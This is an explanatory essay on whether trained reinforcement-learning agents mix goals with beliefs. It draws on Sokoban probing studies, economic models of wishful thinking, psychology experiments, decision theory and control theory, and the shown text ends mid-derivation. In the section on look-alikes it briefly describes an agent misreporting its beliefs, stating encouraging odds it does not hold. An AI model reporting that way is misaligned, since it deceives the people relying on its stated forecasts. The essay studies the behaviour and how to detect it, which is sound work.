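# Wishful thinking and the mixing of goals and beliefs in trained agents

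## What a trained agent is and where beliefs and goals could sit in it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that the training process gives the agent after each step. To act well, an agent needs some way to predict what its actions will lead to and something that makes it favour some outcomes over others. In people we call these beliefs and desires, and people sometimes expect something because they want it. The same could happen in a trained agent, because in many agents no engineer decided which part of the network should hold the predictions and which part the preferences.

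In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player moves around walls on an 8-by-8 grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. One careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned the game from reward over 250 million moves. The network had no built-in component for predicting the board, but the researchers could read from its internal activity which way it would later push a box off a given square. It had learned to forecast the results of its own plan. Suppose that a plan works only if a box gets past a certain wall, and that the network has too little computing time to settle whether it can. Training has rewarded the network for solving puzzles and never directly for accurate forecasts. Does this bias the forecast towards the box getting through?

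Here, an agent "wants" an outcome if its design or training makes it choose actions that lead to that outcome, whether or not it feels anything.

### The basic terms, with one small gamble

At each step, the environment is in some state (in Sokoban, the positions of the player and the boxes). The agent chooses an action, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward. Sokoban has far too many states to write out, so we use a single bet for the arithmetic.

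The agent has two actions. The safe one always gives a reward of 1. The risky one gives 4 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, so its expected reward, meaning its average over very many plays, is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.4. This is less than 1, so an agent with accurate beliefs chooses the safe action. The risky action would be better only if the chance of winning were above 0.25, since 4 × 0.25 = 1.

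In the introduction to *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Sutton and Barto divide a learning system of this kind into four parts. Every such system has a policy and a reward, most also estimate a value function, and some have a world model. All four have simple counterparts in the gamble.

The policy is the rule that maps what the agent has observed to its next action. "Always play safe" and "play risky one time in ten" are both policies. The reward is the number the agent receives, here 1, 4 or 0, and it defines what counts as doing well.

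The value function is an estimate of the total reward to expect from a state, or from an action in a state. In the gamble the safe action has value 1 and the risky action 0.4. Longer tasks need a sum over steps:

V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], starting from state s and following a given policy.

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average weighted by probability, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In an example from Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at the start if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. In a task of fixed length, γ can be 1.

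The fourth element, the world model, predicts the next state from the current state and an action. For the gamble, it contains only the fact that the risky action wins with probability 0.1, and not the payoffs. Researchers use the term for different things. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) lists video generators, learned simulators, and models that predict actions along with observations, and notes that one can even view a policy as implicitly containing a world model.

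The value function combines features of beliefs and goals. Like a belief, it is a prediction that can be wrong, but it predicts reward, so it depends on both payoffs and probabilities. For example, a 0.1 chance of a reward of 4 and a 0.2 chance of a reward of 2 both have a value of 0.4, so someone who found only the number 0.4 inside an agent could not tell which case produced it.

Model-based methods use a world model to compare possible futures before acting. Model-free methods don't use one and instead adjust the policy or the value estimates by trial and error. A model-free agent can master the gamble by storing a preference for the safe action, without representing the number 0.1 anywhere. The Sokoban case attracted attention because the agent developed forecasts even though its training was model-free.

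### What the agent cannot see

A Sokoban player sees the whole board, but in most environments the agent sees less. In Murphy's example, an agent in a maze sees only what is in front of it, so the same view, such as a door, could come from many different places, each requiring a different action. To choose well, the agent has to combine its current view with what it saw and did before.

It could store the entire history of observations and actions, but that record grows without limit. Sutton and Barto describe the usual remedy, a compact summary that the agent updates at each step:

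Sₜ₊₁ = u(Sₜ, Aₜ, Oₜ₊₁)

The new summary S depends on the old one, the action A that the agent has just taken and the observation O that followed. In a recurrent network, training shapes the function u, and the summary is the network's hidden state, a list of numbers that it passes from one step to the next. This hidden state is different from the hidden states of the world, which are facts that the agent cannot observe, such as which door it is facing.

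In probability theory, the ideal version of that record is the belief state, which is the probability distribution over the hidden states of the world given everything observed so far. If the maze has two identical doors and the agent has no idea which one is ahead, its belief state is 0.5 for each. If it then steps forward and sees a window, and only one of the doors has a window beside it, the belief state becomes 1 for that door and 0 for the other. In the gamble, after the draw but before the agent sees the result, the belief state is 0.1 for a win and 0.9 for a loss.

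The theory of optimal control under uncertainty builds on belief states, but calculating them exactly takes far too much computation except in small problems. Practical agents use a learned substitute instead, and no one specifies in advance what each number in it should represent.

Researchers therefore have to find out afterwards, often with a probe, which is a small classifier trained to read a quantity from a network's internal activations. In the Sokoban network, each of three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board and updates them three times before each move. Bush and colleagues trained probes that use the 32 numbers for one square to predict whether the next box to leave it will go up, down, left or right, or whether no box will leave it again. With five possible answers, such a probe has 32 × 5 = 160 weights. The right answers came from records of complete games, which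 show what the agent went on to do. A probe this small has little capacity to work out a Sokoban plan itself, so if it succeeds, the information was probably already in the network. As a check, they also trained probes on the raw board.

An agent may also receive its goal as an input. Zhu writes such a goal-conditioned policy as π(a | h, g), the probability of action a given the history h and the task g. The same network could be instructed to collect as many points as possible in the gamble one day, and to hit the 4 as often as possible, regardless of points, on another. The second instruction makes the risky action correct, although the odds are 0.1 under both.

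### Separate parts or a single network

An engineer can keep an agent's predictions and goals separate by building it from a predictor, a reward function and a planner. For the gamble, the predictor returns the odds, 0.1 and 0.9, and the reward function returns the payoffs. The planner multiplies each payoff by its probability, adds the results for each action and picks the action with the larger total. If the prize rises from 4 to 40, the planner switches to the risky action, since 0.1 × 40 = 4, but the predictor still returns 0.1. If the predictor is wrong about the odds, the engineer can correct it by comparing its forecasts with what happened, a comparison that doesn't involve the size of the prize.

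Sutton and Barto draw roughly this kind of agent, with a state-update function, a model, a planner, and a policy with its value function. Reward acts directly on the policy and value function, while the model learns from the stream of states, actions and rewards. Steven Byrnes, in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, has in mind model-based agents whose world model and value function are "separate things written into the source code". He sees a practical advantage in being able to point to where each one sits in memory, even though their contents may be too complicated for anyone to interpret.

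End-to-end training loses that guarantee. The agent is one network with a very large number of weights, and gradient descent adjusts all of them to improve the same objective. It calculates how a tiny change to each weight would alter the objective, moves each weight a little in the direction that improves it, and repeats this many times.

Take a network that plays the risky action with probability q. Its expected reward is

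0.4q + 1(1 − q) = 1 − 0.6q.

Every increase in q lowers the result, so training drives q towards 0 and the agent correctly ends up playing safe. Suppose the network contains a number p that works as an estimate of the chance of winning, and that the network plays risky whenever 4p exceeds 1. If p is 0.3, the network plays risky and loses 0.6 per play on average, which training can correct. If p is 0.2, 0.1 or 0.01, the network plays safe and earns exactly the same reward, so the objective does not favour the one accurate estimate among the three. Every draw that the modular predictor observes tests its accuracy, whereas reward affects the p inside the network only through the actions that p leads to.

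The argument for end-to-end training has always been that it performs better. Robots used to rely on vision software that engineers built separately and that typically did not improve while the robot learned its task. In *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies*, Levine, Finn and colleagues (2015) trained a single network of about 92,000 weights to go from a camera image to the turning forces at a robot's joints, for jobs such as screwing a cap onto a bottle. The network learned by copying simpler controllers that reinforcement learning had fitted to the task. They found that joint training gave more consistent results than training vision and control separately. They attribute this to the vision layers being able to adapt to what the task needs, and the motor layers to the faults of the vision.

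That adaptation also makes the predictions of such a network hard to trust. A layer that has adjusted to help with bottle caps may no longer represent the scene neutrally. The two designs are not sharply separated, though, even in this example. Levine and colleagues first pretrained the vision layers to predict the positions of objects, which is purely descriptive, and then adjusted them through joint training on the task.

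Reward training also leaves open what goal the finished network has. Byrnes stresses that in a model-free agent, planning may or may not arise inside the network, and if it does, its goal may or may not match the reward. A Sokoban network could in principle have learned to prefer some pattern of play that merely correlated with solving puzzles in training. A bias towards wanted outcomes could therefore favour either high reward or whatever else the network has learned to pursue.

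### Direction of fit

If no one labels the parts of an agent, an observer needs a criterion for telling belief-like internal states from desire-like ones. One criterion from philosophy is direction of fit, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* associates with Elizabeth Anscombe, John Searle and Lloyd Humberstone. A belief is supposed to match the world, so it can be true or false, and it should change if it is false. A desire is instead satisfied or unsatisfied, and the world has to change to satisfy an unsatisfied one.

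In the gamble, beliefs and goals are easy to tell apart. An agent that puts the chance of winning at 0.1, and then sees the risky action pay out 30 times in 100 plays, should move its estimate most of the way to 0.3. A hundred losses in a row would be a reason to lower the estimate, but not to care less about getting the payoff of 4.

Beliefs and goals are harder to separate in trained systems. *Direction of Fit*, an essay on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, gives a second-hand account of a robot that shakes hands. The robot starts with an expectation of how a handshake goes, and a single parameter controls how far it revises that expectation when it meets a real hand. When the parameter is low, the expectation works as a desire, and the robot forces the other hand to follow it. When the parameter is high, the same expectation works as a belief, and the robot gives way, which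 makes the handshake limp. The Sokoban network's forecasts can also be partly both. "The next box to leave this square will go left" is a prediction, but if the network acts on it, it is also part of the plan that sends the box left.

*Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (Sobel and Copp, 2001) rejects the criterion as an account of how beliefs differ from desires. Other philosophers think a tendency to fit the world is not enough to make a state a belief. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many theorists hold that a state is a belief only if the norm of truth governs it. By that standard, a network trained purely on reward may contain no beliefs, because truth influences its weights only where it increases reward. The weaker term "belief-like" avoids the dispute by covering any internal state that responds to evidence and is used as a forecast in choosing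 actions.

Classifying a language model's state as a belief or a desire can change how we expect it to respond to evidence. The Alignment Forum essay considers a chatbot that refuses to discuss a certain topic. It treats saying that the model wants its assistant character to avoid the topic as equivalent to saying that the model has a very firm expectation that the character never raises it. Both descriptions fit the refusals, but they differ on what should happen if the model sees a long transcript in which the assistant talks about the topic freely. The transcript should weaken an expectation, but it gives no reason for a desire to weaken.

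## What wishful thinking is, and what only looks like it

An agent thinks wishfully about an outcome if, given the same evidence, it would have thought the outcome less likely had it wanted it less. We can test for this in the gamble by cutting the prize from 4 to 2, leaving the odds at one in ten, and asking the agent again how likely a win is. An agent with a separate predictor answers 0.1 both times. If an agent gives a lower probability the second time, wanting the prize had raised its first answer.

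A belief counts as wishful thinking only if desire helped cause it, so a forecast that is merely too high does not qualify. A player who wins three of the first ten plays by luck may estimate the chance of winning at 0.3 without desire playing any part. Agreement between people's hopes and their expectations is also weak evidence of wishful thinking. *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007), a review of psychology experiments, cites the 1932 US presidential election, in which 93% of Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win and 73% of Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to. Hope may have produced those forecasts, but some voters may have come to prefer the candidate they already expected to win, and what voters knew about a candidate may have shaped both their preference and their forecast.

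Krizan and Windschitl also set aside outcomes that the forecaster can influence. A runner who wants to win trains harder, so her desire is a good reason to raise her forecast. Trained agents also influence much of what they predict. The Sokoban network forecasts which way it will push a box, and that forecast should depend on its goal. Wishful thinking could only show up in its estimate of something it cannot change, such as whether the walls leave room for the box to pass.

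It also matters who sets the stakes. If a player chooses what to bet on, the bet and the belief will agree even in a perfectly objective player, because people bet on what they expect. Hawthorne-Madell and Goodman, in *So good it has to be true*, therefore used a spinning wheel to assign the stakes. They write the two kinds of belief as versions of Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on evidence:

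objective: P(b | e) ∝ P(e | b) × P(b)

wishful: P(b | e, d) ∝ P(e | b) × P(b | d)

Here b is a hypothesis about the world, such as "the risky action wins one time in ten", e is the evidence, d is what the agent desires, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Both agents weigh the evidence the same way, but the wishful one starts from a prior (its opinion before seeing the evidence) that favours what it wants.

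### A model in which the agent chooses its beliefs

Caplin and Leahy (2019), in *Wishful Thinking*, give an economic model of how desire could bend a belief. They assume that part of a person's present well-being comes from anticipating the future, so believing in a good outcome feels good now. Against this they set a cost that rises as the belief departs from what an objective observer would think. Write p for the probabilities that the evidence supports, q for the probabilities that the agent comes to believe, and u for the payoff of each outcome. For a given action, the agent picks q to maximise

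Σ qᵢuᵢ − λ Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

The first sum is the expected payoff if q were true. The second is the relative entropy between q and p, which is 0 when the two are equal and larger the more clearly the evidence would contradict q. The weight λ sets how much accuracy counts.

Raising qᵢ slightly changes the total at the rate uᵢ − λ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) − λ. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the agent can only move probability from one outcome to another. It has nothing left to gain from such moves when the rate is the same for every outcome, which means that ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) equals uᵢ/λ plus a constant. Taking exponentials gives

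qᵢ = pᵢ exp(uᵢ/λ) / Z, where Z = Σ pⱼ exp(uⱼ/λ).

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula is called an exponential tilt because it multiplies each probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the payoff.

In the gamble with λ = 1, winning gets a weight of 0.1 × e⁴ = 5.46 and losing gets 0.9 × e⁰ = 0.9. The agent therefore believes its chance of winning is 5.46 / 6.36, or about 0.86, when the true chance is 0.10. To compare actions, it puts the best q back into the objective, which gives λ ln Z. For the risky action, Z is 6.36, so the value is ln 6.36 = 1.85. The safe action is worth 1, so the agent gambles and earns an average of 0.4 per play instead of 1.

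| Cost weight λ | Believed chance of winning if it gambles | Value it gives the risky action | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 1.85 | risky |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.99 | safe |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.63 | safe |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.48 | safe |

At a weight of 2, the agent would put the chance at 0.45, which would make gambling look worth 1.8. It still plays safe because the value in the table includes a penalty for holding that belief. Training on reward would correct only the tilt at a weight of 1, because that is the only tilt in the table that changes the choice.

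In this model, an agent's beliefs depend on which action it chooses. The safe action gives the same reward whatever the draw, so an agent that chooses it has no reason to overestimate the chance of a win. Caplin and Leahy cite a race-track study in which bettors who had just placed a bet rated their horse's chances higher than bettors still waiting in line did.

The tilt leaves an outcome with probability 0 at 0, and it can raise a near-certain one only slightly. With the gamble's payoffs and λ = 1, the gap between q and p is widest when p is about 0.12, so a one-in-ten chance is close to the worst case.

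The tilt can also lead to inaction. Caplin and Leahy describe a person who can do a chore now, at a burden of 1, or wait. If they wait, the burden will be 0.5 if they turn out to be free later and 2 if they are busy. Both are equally likely, so the average burden of waiting is 1.25. At a weight of 1, the wishful thinker estimates an 82% chance of being free, expects waiting to carry a burden of 0.77, and puts the chore off.

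*Wishful Thinking is Risky Thinking* (Burgh and Melo, 2024) keeps this structure but allows a family of cost functions. Beliefs shift towards the better outcomes under all of them, but by very different amounts. If the cost is the squared gap (qᵢ − pᵢ)² divided by pᵢ and summed over outcomes, the believed chance in the gamble rises only to 0.28. The agent then values an action at its mean payoff plus a quarter of the payoff's variance, here 0.4 + 1.44/4 = 0.76, and plays safe. Under another cost function, a prize of 4 that the evidence makes nearly impossible still gets a believed probability close to 0.75. The figure of 0.86 therefore depends on using relative entropy as the cost, as well as on the weight of 1.

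Burgh and Melo also link the model to finance, where λ ln Z is known as the entropic risk measure, a way of turning an uncertain payoff into a single number. A wishful agent picks the action that scores highest on this measure, so it behaves like a risk seeker. *Persuading a Wishful Thinker* (2020) describes the same agent as acting like one with accurate beliefs whose payoffs have passed through an exponential function. In the gamble, the safe action then counts as e¹ = 2.72 and the risky one as 0.1 × 54.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 6.36. An observer who sees only the choice cannot tell whether the agent has distorted beliefs or prefers risk.

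The assumption that anticipation brings pleasure is about people and need not hold for a trained network. The formula still matters for networks because some machine-learning methods that make predictions conditional on success produce the same tilt.

### What experiments on people show

People expect wishful thinking from one another. Hawthorne-Madell and Goodman showed about 100 participants a game in which a marble falls through a board of pegs, and asked how likely a player named Josh thought the marble was to land in a particular spot. Participants' answers were about 6 points higher when that spot would win Josh money, and about 5 points lower when it would cost him money.

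It is harder to show that people really think this way. In a 1951 experiment that Krizan and Windschitl describe, children drew cards from packs after learning what share were picture cards. When the share was one in ten, almost half of the children expected to draw a picture card if it would earn them a point, but none did if it would lose them a point. The effect is weaker in adults: across 12 samples playing games of chance, the odds of predicting an outcome were about 2.3 times as high when the participant wanted it.

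But when experimenters asked how likely the outcome was, or how confident the participant felt, the effect disappeared, averaging 0.01 standard deviations over nine samples. In five samples where participants judged the likelihood of more natural events, it was 0.20, which is conventionally small.

Park, Windschitl and colleagues, in *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments*, found a similar split when nobody had supplied the odds. They led viewers to favour one side, then showed them most of a close basketball game or endurance race. Viewers leaned towards their own side more when asked who would win than when asked who was more likely to win, although both questions had only two possible answers. The researchers think that asking for a prediction invites a hunch. They also mention a study in which many oil-industry experts predicted that a well would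 succeed while putting its chances below 30%.

Weak evidence allows more bias. *The Desirability Bias in Predictions under Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty*, by Windschitl, Miller and colleagues, describes experiments in which participants predicted races between toy cars. They favoured their own team's car more when the two cars looked equally fast. The researchers also expected more bias on courses full of random obstacles, where any prediction is partly a guess, but the overall results did not support this.

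*Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments on wishful thinking about bad outcomes, with 1,714 participants. Participants said which of two kinds of pattern had appeared on a screen. One kind could bring a mild electric shock or a loss of money, and their answer had no influence on whether it did. Participants were less accurate at recognising the patterns linked to a shock or loss, especially when the patterns were hard to make out. When participants could gain money instead of losing it, the effect disappeared and the researchers found signs of pessimism.

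Some of these results fit the economists' model poorly. The model predicts more bias when more is at stake, but larger losses made participants more anxious without a statistically significant change in wishful thinking. Much larger bonuses for accuracy did not reduce wishful thinking in the first three experiments. They reduced it only in a task where extra effort could produce clearer evidence.

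Other findings have not held up well. Mayraz (2013), in *Wishful Thinking*, paid participants according to the future value of a financial asset and concluded that the bias is pervasive, but Engelmann and colleagues report that a replication of his work found the opposite tendency. Vosgerau (2010), in *How prevalent is wishful thinking*, traced both optimism and pessimism to misattributed arousal, but a 2016 attempt to replicate that study failed. Psychologists also disagree about the mechanism. *The cognitive mechanisms behind wishful predictions* (2026) describes two possible mechanisms, in which desire changes either how people gather evidence or how much evidence they require before giving the answer they like.

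### Four look-alikes

**Selective modelling.** An agent that predicts only what matters to its goal has a model of the world that depends on that goal, but the model need not be biased towards good outcomes. A network can play the gamble without representing the colour of the machine, so training may never lead it to do so. Some methods encourage this selectivity by requiring only that a world model imply the correct values.

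Changing the size of the prize is a poor test here, because a selective agent may stop tracking the odds of a prize that has become worthless. A better test moves the prize to a different outcome. Suppose the risky action draws a ball that is red one time in ten and otherwise white. In the first version red pays 4, and in the second white pays 4 instead. The draw matters to the choice in both versions, so an accurate selective agent estimates the probability of red at 0.1 in both. A wishful agent with a cost weight of 1 lowers its estimate from 0.86 in the first to 0.002 in the second.

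**Maximisation bias** is the optimism that comes from choosing the highest of several noisy estimates, even if each estimate is unbiased. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and the agent's estimate of each is independently +1 or −1 with equal chance. The higher estimate is +1 in three of the four cases and −1 in the fourth, so on average it is 3/4 − 1/4 = 0.5. Methods that estimate a state's value from the highest estimate among its available actions repeat this error at every step and pass it back to earlier states.

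The same thing happens with probabilities. Suppose an agent tries ten risky machines ten times each, all with a true winning chance of 0.1, and keeps the one with the most wins. That machine's record will show a winning rate of about 0.26 on average, just above the 0.25 at which gambling starts to look worthwhile. Fresh data on the chosen machine can show whether the agent is wishful. An unbiased agent's new estimate averages 0.1, whereas a wishful agent skews the new data too. Engineers use the same idea to correct for selection, keeping two independent sets of estimates, one for choosing an action and the other for valuing it.

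**Deliberate optimism for exploration.** An agent that gives up on an action after a few bad results may miss a good one. Designers therefore often make it act on an optimistic estimate for actions it has rarely tried, such as the highest chance of winning consistent with the data. A common approximation is the observed rate plus two standard errors. After one win in 10 plays, this estimate is about 0.29, so the agent keeps gambling. After 10 wins in 100 plays, it is 0.16, and the agent switches to the safe action.

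This optimism is the hardest of the four to distinguish from wishful thinking, because the optimistic number depends on which outcome pays. More data at the same winning rate usually separates them, since the optimistic number shrinks towards 0.1 while a tilt with a fixed weight stays at 0.86. The test can fail if the cost weight grows with the evidence, because the tilt then shrinks too, and Caplin and Leahy suggest that there is little room for wishful thinking about a coin that people know to be fair. When the test fails, it is necessary to check whether the agent also keeps the plain observed rate and uses the higher figure only to decide what to try.

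**Misreporting.** An agent can hold an accurate belief and state a different one, for instance because training rewarded it for encouraging answers. It might say its chance of winning is 0.86 and then play safe. Rewarding accuracy can expose this. Suppose the agent's reward is 1 minus the squared difference between its stated probability and the result, with a win counted as 1 and a loss as 0. If it believes the chance is 0.1, it expects a reward of 0.91 for saying 0.1 and 0.33 for saying 0.86. A misreporting agent that cares about this reward switches to 0.1, but a wishful agent keeps saying 0.86 because it believes it.

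The psychologist Julian Rotter raised the same doubt about the early card experiments in 1954. Participants had no reason to separate what they expected from what they hoped for, so they may simply have stated their hopes. Later experimenters stressed accuracy in their instructions or paid for it. Krizan and Windschitl compared studies with and without such incentives and found odds ratios of 2.09 and 2.31, respectively. The difference was not statistically significant, but they warn that there were too few studies to conclude that incentives make no difference.

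## The ideal of keeping beliefs and desires separate

To call a belief biased by desire, we need a standard that an unbiased belief would meet. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, supplies one. It tells an agent to choose the action a with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(s) × U(a, s)

The sum runs over the possible states of the world, s. P(s) is the agent's probability for a state, and the utility U(a, s) measures how much the agent values the result of taking action a in that state. If utility is simply the reward, this is the sum that gave the risky action a value of 0.4 in the gamble. The formula combines beliefs, P(s), with desires, U(a, s), only by multiplying them in each term.

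### Savage's theorem

The formula applies to an agent that already has a probability function and a utility function. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to derive both from the agent's preferences between acts alone, where an act is a function that assigns a consequence to every state of the world. He proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy seven axioms chooses as if it were maximising Σ P(s) × U(f(s)), where f(s) is the consequence of act f in state s. P is unique, and U is unique except for its zero point and unit. U depends only on the consequence, so a payoff of 4 has the same utility in every state.

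Savage assumed that the agent can compare any two acts and that its preferences are transitive, meaning that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. He also assumed the sure-thing principle, under which an agent comparing two acts can ignore any state where both have the same consequence. He illustrated the idea with a businessman who would buy a property if the Democrats won the next election and would also buy it if the Republicans won. The businessman should buy without waiting for the result.

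Two other axioms keep beliefs and desires apart. One requires the agent to rank consequences the same way in every state. The other requires that the size of the prize not affect which event the agent prefers to bet on. Suppose a ball drawn from a bag is red one time in ten, and a die shows a six one time in six. An agent that prefers to bet on the six for a prize of 2 must also prefer it for a prize of 4. Suppose an agent is hopeful only about red, and estimates the chance of red at 0.1 when the prize is 2 but 0.3 when the prize is 4. It violates this axiom because it switches its bet from the six to red when the prize increases.

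The remaining axioms are more technical. The agent must care about something, and there must be events of very small probability, which a long series of coin tosses would provide.

These are strong assumptions. A cold drink is worth more on a hot day, so its value varies with the state. We can deal with this in Savage's framework by redescribing the consequence as "a cold drink on a hot day", but the agent then has to rank impossible acts, such as one that delivers this consequence on a cold day.

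The theorem also covers only an agent's choices, not how it arrives at them. The wishful agent in Caplin and Leahy's model can satisfy every axiom, because it chooses as if it had accurate beliefs and exponentially inflated payoffs. Applying Savage's method to its choices would therefore yield a belief of 0.1 that it will win the gamble, although its belief in the model is 0.86. The practical case for separating beliefs from desires rests on what an agent gains by computing its beliefs without using its goals.

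### A belief that serves any reward

The gain is clearest when the agent cannot see the whole state of the world. Researchers call such a problem a partially observable Markov decision process. The agent holds a belief state b, takes an action a and receives an observation o. The Bayesian filter then computes the new belief state b′:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′) × Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / N

T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the world moves from state s to state s′ after the action, and O(o | s′) is the probability of the observation in the new state. The sum over all old states s predicts the new state. The factor O then raises the probability of states that make the observation likely, and N makes the probabilities add up to 1.

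In the gamble, suppose the machine has already made its draw, and a light on it flashes 80% of the time for a winning draw and 20% of the time for a losing one. A flash raises the chance of a win from 0.1 to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18) = 0.31. If the machine then has a 50% chance of redrawing, the prediction step lowers the chance of a win to 0.5 × 0.31 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.20. A second flash raises it to 0.51.

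The calculation uses the odds and the reliability of the light, but not the prize. In Zhu's version of the problem, the probabilities of the next state and observation depend on the environment, and the task affects only the reward function. Reward can still be evidence. An agent that receives a reward of 4 learns that the draw was a winning one, but only because it observes the payout, and it could learn the same thing from a printed ticket. Goals also influence which evidence an agent collects. A robot that wants to reach a door may take a detour past a landmark to work out its own position, but its goal should not affect what it concludes from seeing the landmark.

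The belief state contains everything from the past that the agent needs, whatever the reward. James (2012), in *Information States in Control Theory*, derives this by averaging the cost in two stages, first over the hidden state given the observations and then over the observations. For rewards, the first stage gives the expected reward of an action now, Σ b(s) r(s, a), where r is the reward function. This depends on the past only through b. The probability of each next observation also depends only on b and a, and so does the next belief state. The agent can therefore plan as if b were a fully visible state:

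V(b) = max over a of [ Σ b(s) r(s, a) + γ Σ P(o | b, a) V(b′) ]

Here V(b) is the highest total reward the agent can expect starting from b, and the second sum runs over observations. The reward function r appears in this formula but not in the filter. If two histories of flashes lead to the same belief state, no reward of this kind could make it worth remembering which one occurred. If the designer changes the prize, the agent needs a new plan but can keep its belief.

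The argument assumes that T and O are correct, that total reward is a sum over steps, and that the agent can carry out the calculations. It shows that an optimal agent can consist of a filter followed by a planner. But a network trained on reward may not be organised this way, and only tests of trained networks can show whether it is.

### Estimation and control

Control engineering, which deals with steering physical systems, has a case where estimating the system's state and choosing actions both have exact solutions. The system changes linearly, the noise is Gaussian (it follows a bell curve), and the agent minimises a quadratic cost instead of maximising reward. This cost grows with the square of the error and of the effort.

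The lecture notes *Risk Sensitive Utility* (2023), which follow work by the mathematician Peter Whittle, include a one-step example. An object is at a distance x from its desired position, and a push of size u moves it to x − u. The cost is

½ [ R u² + S (x − u)² ]

where R is the price of effort and S the price of ending up in the wrong place. If the agent can see x, its best push is Sx / (S + R), which is half the distance when R and S are both 1.

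Suppose the agent has only noisy measurements, which give x a mean of x̂ and a variance of P. The average of (x − u)² is then (x̂ − u)² + P. Since P is the same for every push, it doesn't affect the choice, and the best push is S x̂ / (S + R), the same push the agent would choose if its estimate x̂ were the true distance.

This pattern also holds over many steps. The Kalman filter, which is the Bayesian filter for this type of system, computes x̂ from the dynamics and the noise, without using R or S. The number that multiplies x̂ comes from the Riccati equation, which uses the dynamics, R and S but not the noise. An engineer who installs a better sensor therefore only has to redo the filter, and if the client starts to care more about precision, the engineer only has to redo the multiplier.

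Acting on a single best estimate is called certainty equivalence, and it is a stronger property than separation. The most likely outcome of the gamble is a loss, so an agent that acted on this outcome alone would turn down the risky action even for a prize of 40, when the action is worth 4 on average. Separation still works in the gamble, but the planner needs the whole probability distribution.

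### Why an agent should want evidence

An agent that keeps its beliefs separate from its desires also has a reason to look at evidence before acting. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent satisfying Savage's theory never expects to do better by ignoring free evidence. Torsell (2024) traces the history of this result in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. Frank Ramsey had already reached it in an unpublished note, and Hosiasson published a forerunner in 1931.

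The proof compares two ways of choosing. Without the evidence, the agent picks one action to cover all the results e that it might have seen. With the evidence, it can pick a different action for each:

Σ P(e) × max EU(a | e) ≥ max Σ P(e) × EU(a | e)

Each maximum is over actions. The agent could always ignore the result and pick the same action as before, so its expected utility cannot fall. It rises if some result would change the choice.

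The light in the gamble is an example. Without it, the agent plays safe and gets 1. The light flashes 26% of the time. When it does, the chance of winning is 0.31, so the risky action has an expected reward of 1.23. The rest of the time the agent plays safe. With the light, its expected reward is therefore 0.26 × 1.23 + 0.74 × 1 = 1.06.

Good assumed that the agent updates its beliefs by conditionalisation, the rule that Bayes' formula expresses, and maximises expected utility both before and after the observation. The result also requires that looking does not itself reduce the payoffs or affect the events that decide whether an action succeeds. If the owner of the machine cuts the safe payment to 0.9 for players who look at the light, the average falls to 0.99 and looking is a mistake. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the conclusion plainly false and examines what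 the proof presupposes. Graves, in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, relaxes an assumption by extending the result to evidence that the agent is unsure of.

A wishful agent can prefer not to look at the light. The Caplin and Leahy agent with a cost weight of 1 values the gamble at 1.85. If it forecasts the light accurately but will think wishfully about the draw afterwards, it would value the risky action at 2.86 after a flash and play safe otherwise, so looking is worth 0.26 × 2.86 + 0.74 × 1 = 1.48 to it. Because this is less than 1.85, it refuses to look, although looking would raise its actual average earnings from 0.4 to 1.06. If it is equally wishful about whether the light will flash, looking is worth 1.88 and it agrees to look. The second result fits Good's theorem, because such an agent chooses exactly as Savage's axioms require.

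### When the cost is exponentiated

Some controllers need to avoid rare disasters even if this raises the average cost. Risk-sensitive control achieves this by minimising

(1/θ) ln E[ exp(θC) ]

where C is the total cost and a positive θ sets how averse to risk the controller is. For small θ, the formula is approximately the average cost plus θ/2 times its variance. Under this objective, the best estimate of the state depends on the cost function.

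Suppose one machine in ten has a hidden fault that has already caused 2 units of damage, which the agent has not seen. Repairing the machine now costs 1. Without a repair, a fault will cause another 2 units of damage. Leaving the machine alone therefore costs a further 0.2 on average, so an agent that minimises average cost leaves it. The agent can ignore the earlier damage because its choice does not change it.

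With θ = 1, the agent compares averages of exp(C). Repairing gives 0.1 × e³ + 0.9 × e¹ = 4.46, and leaving gives 0.1 × e⁴ + 0.9 × e⁰ = 6.36, so it repairs. If it ignored the past damage, it would get 2.72 for repairing and 1.64 for leaving, and would wrongly leave the machine alone. Past damage matters because the exponential of a sum is a product, so past costs multiply future ones. A faulty machine and a sound one have different past costs, so this factor doesn't cancel out.

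The agent can build the factor into its belief. It multiplies the probability of a fault, 0.1, by e², which gives 0.74 against 0.9 for a sound machine. After rescaling, the chance of a fault is 0.45, and an agent that plans with this figure can forget the past damage. Doing the same at every step gives a modified filter:

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) × Σ T(s′ | s, a) exp(θ c(s, a)) b(s)

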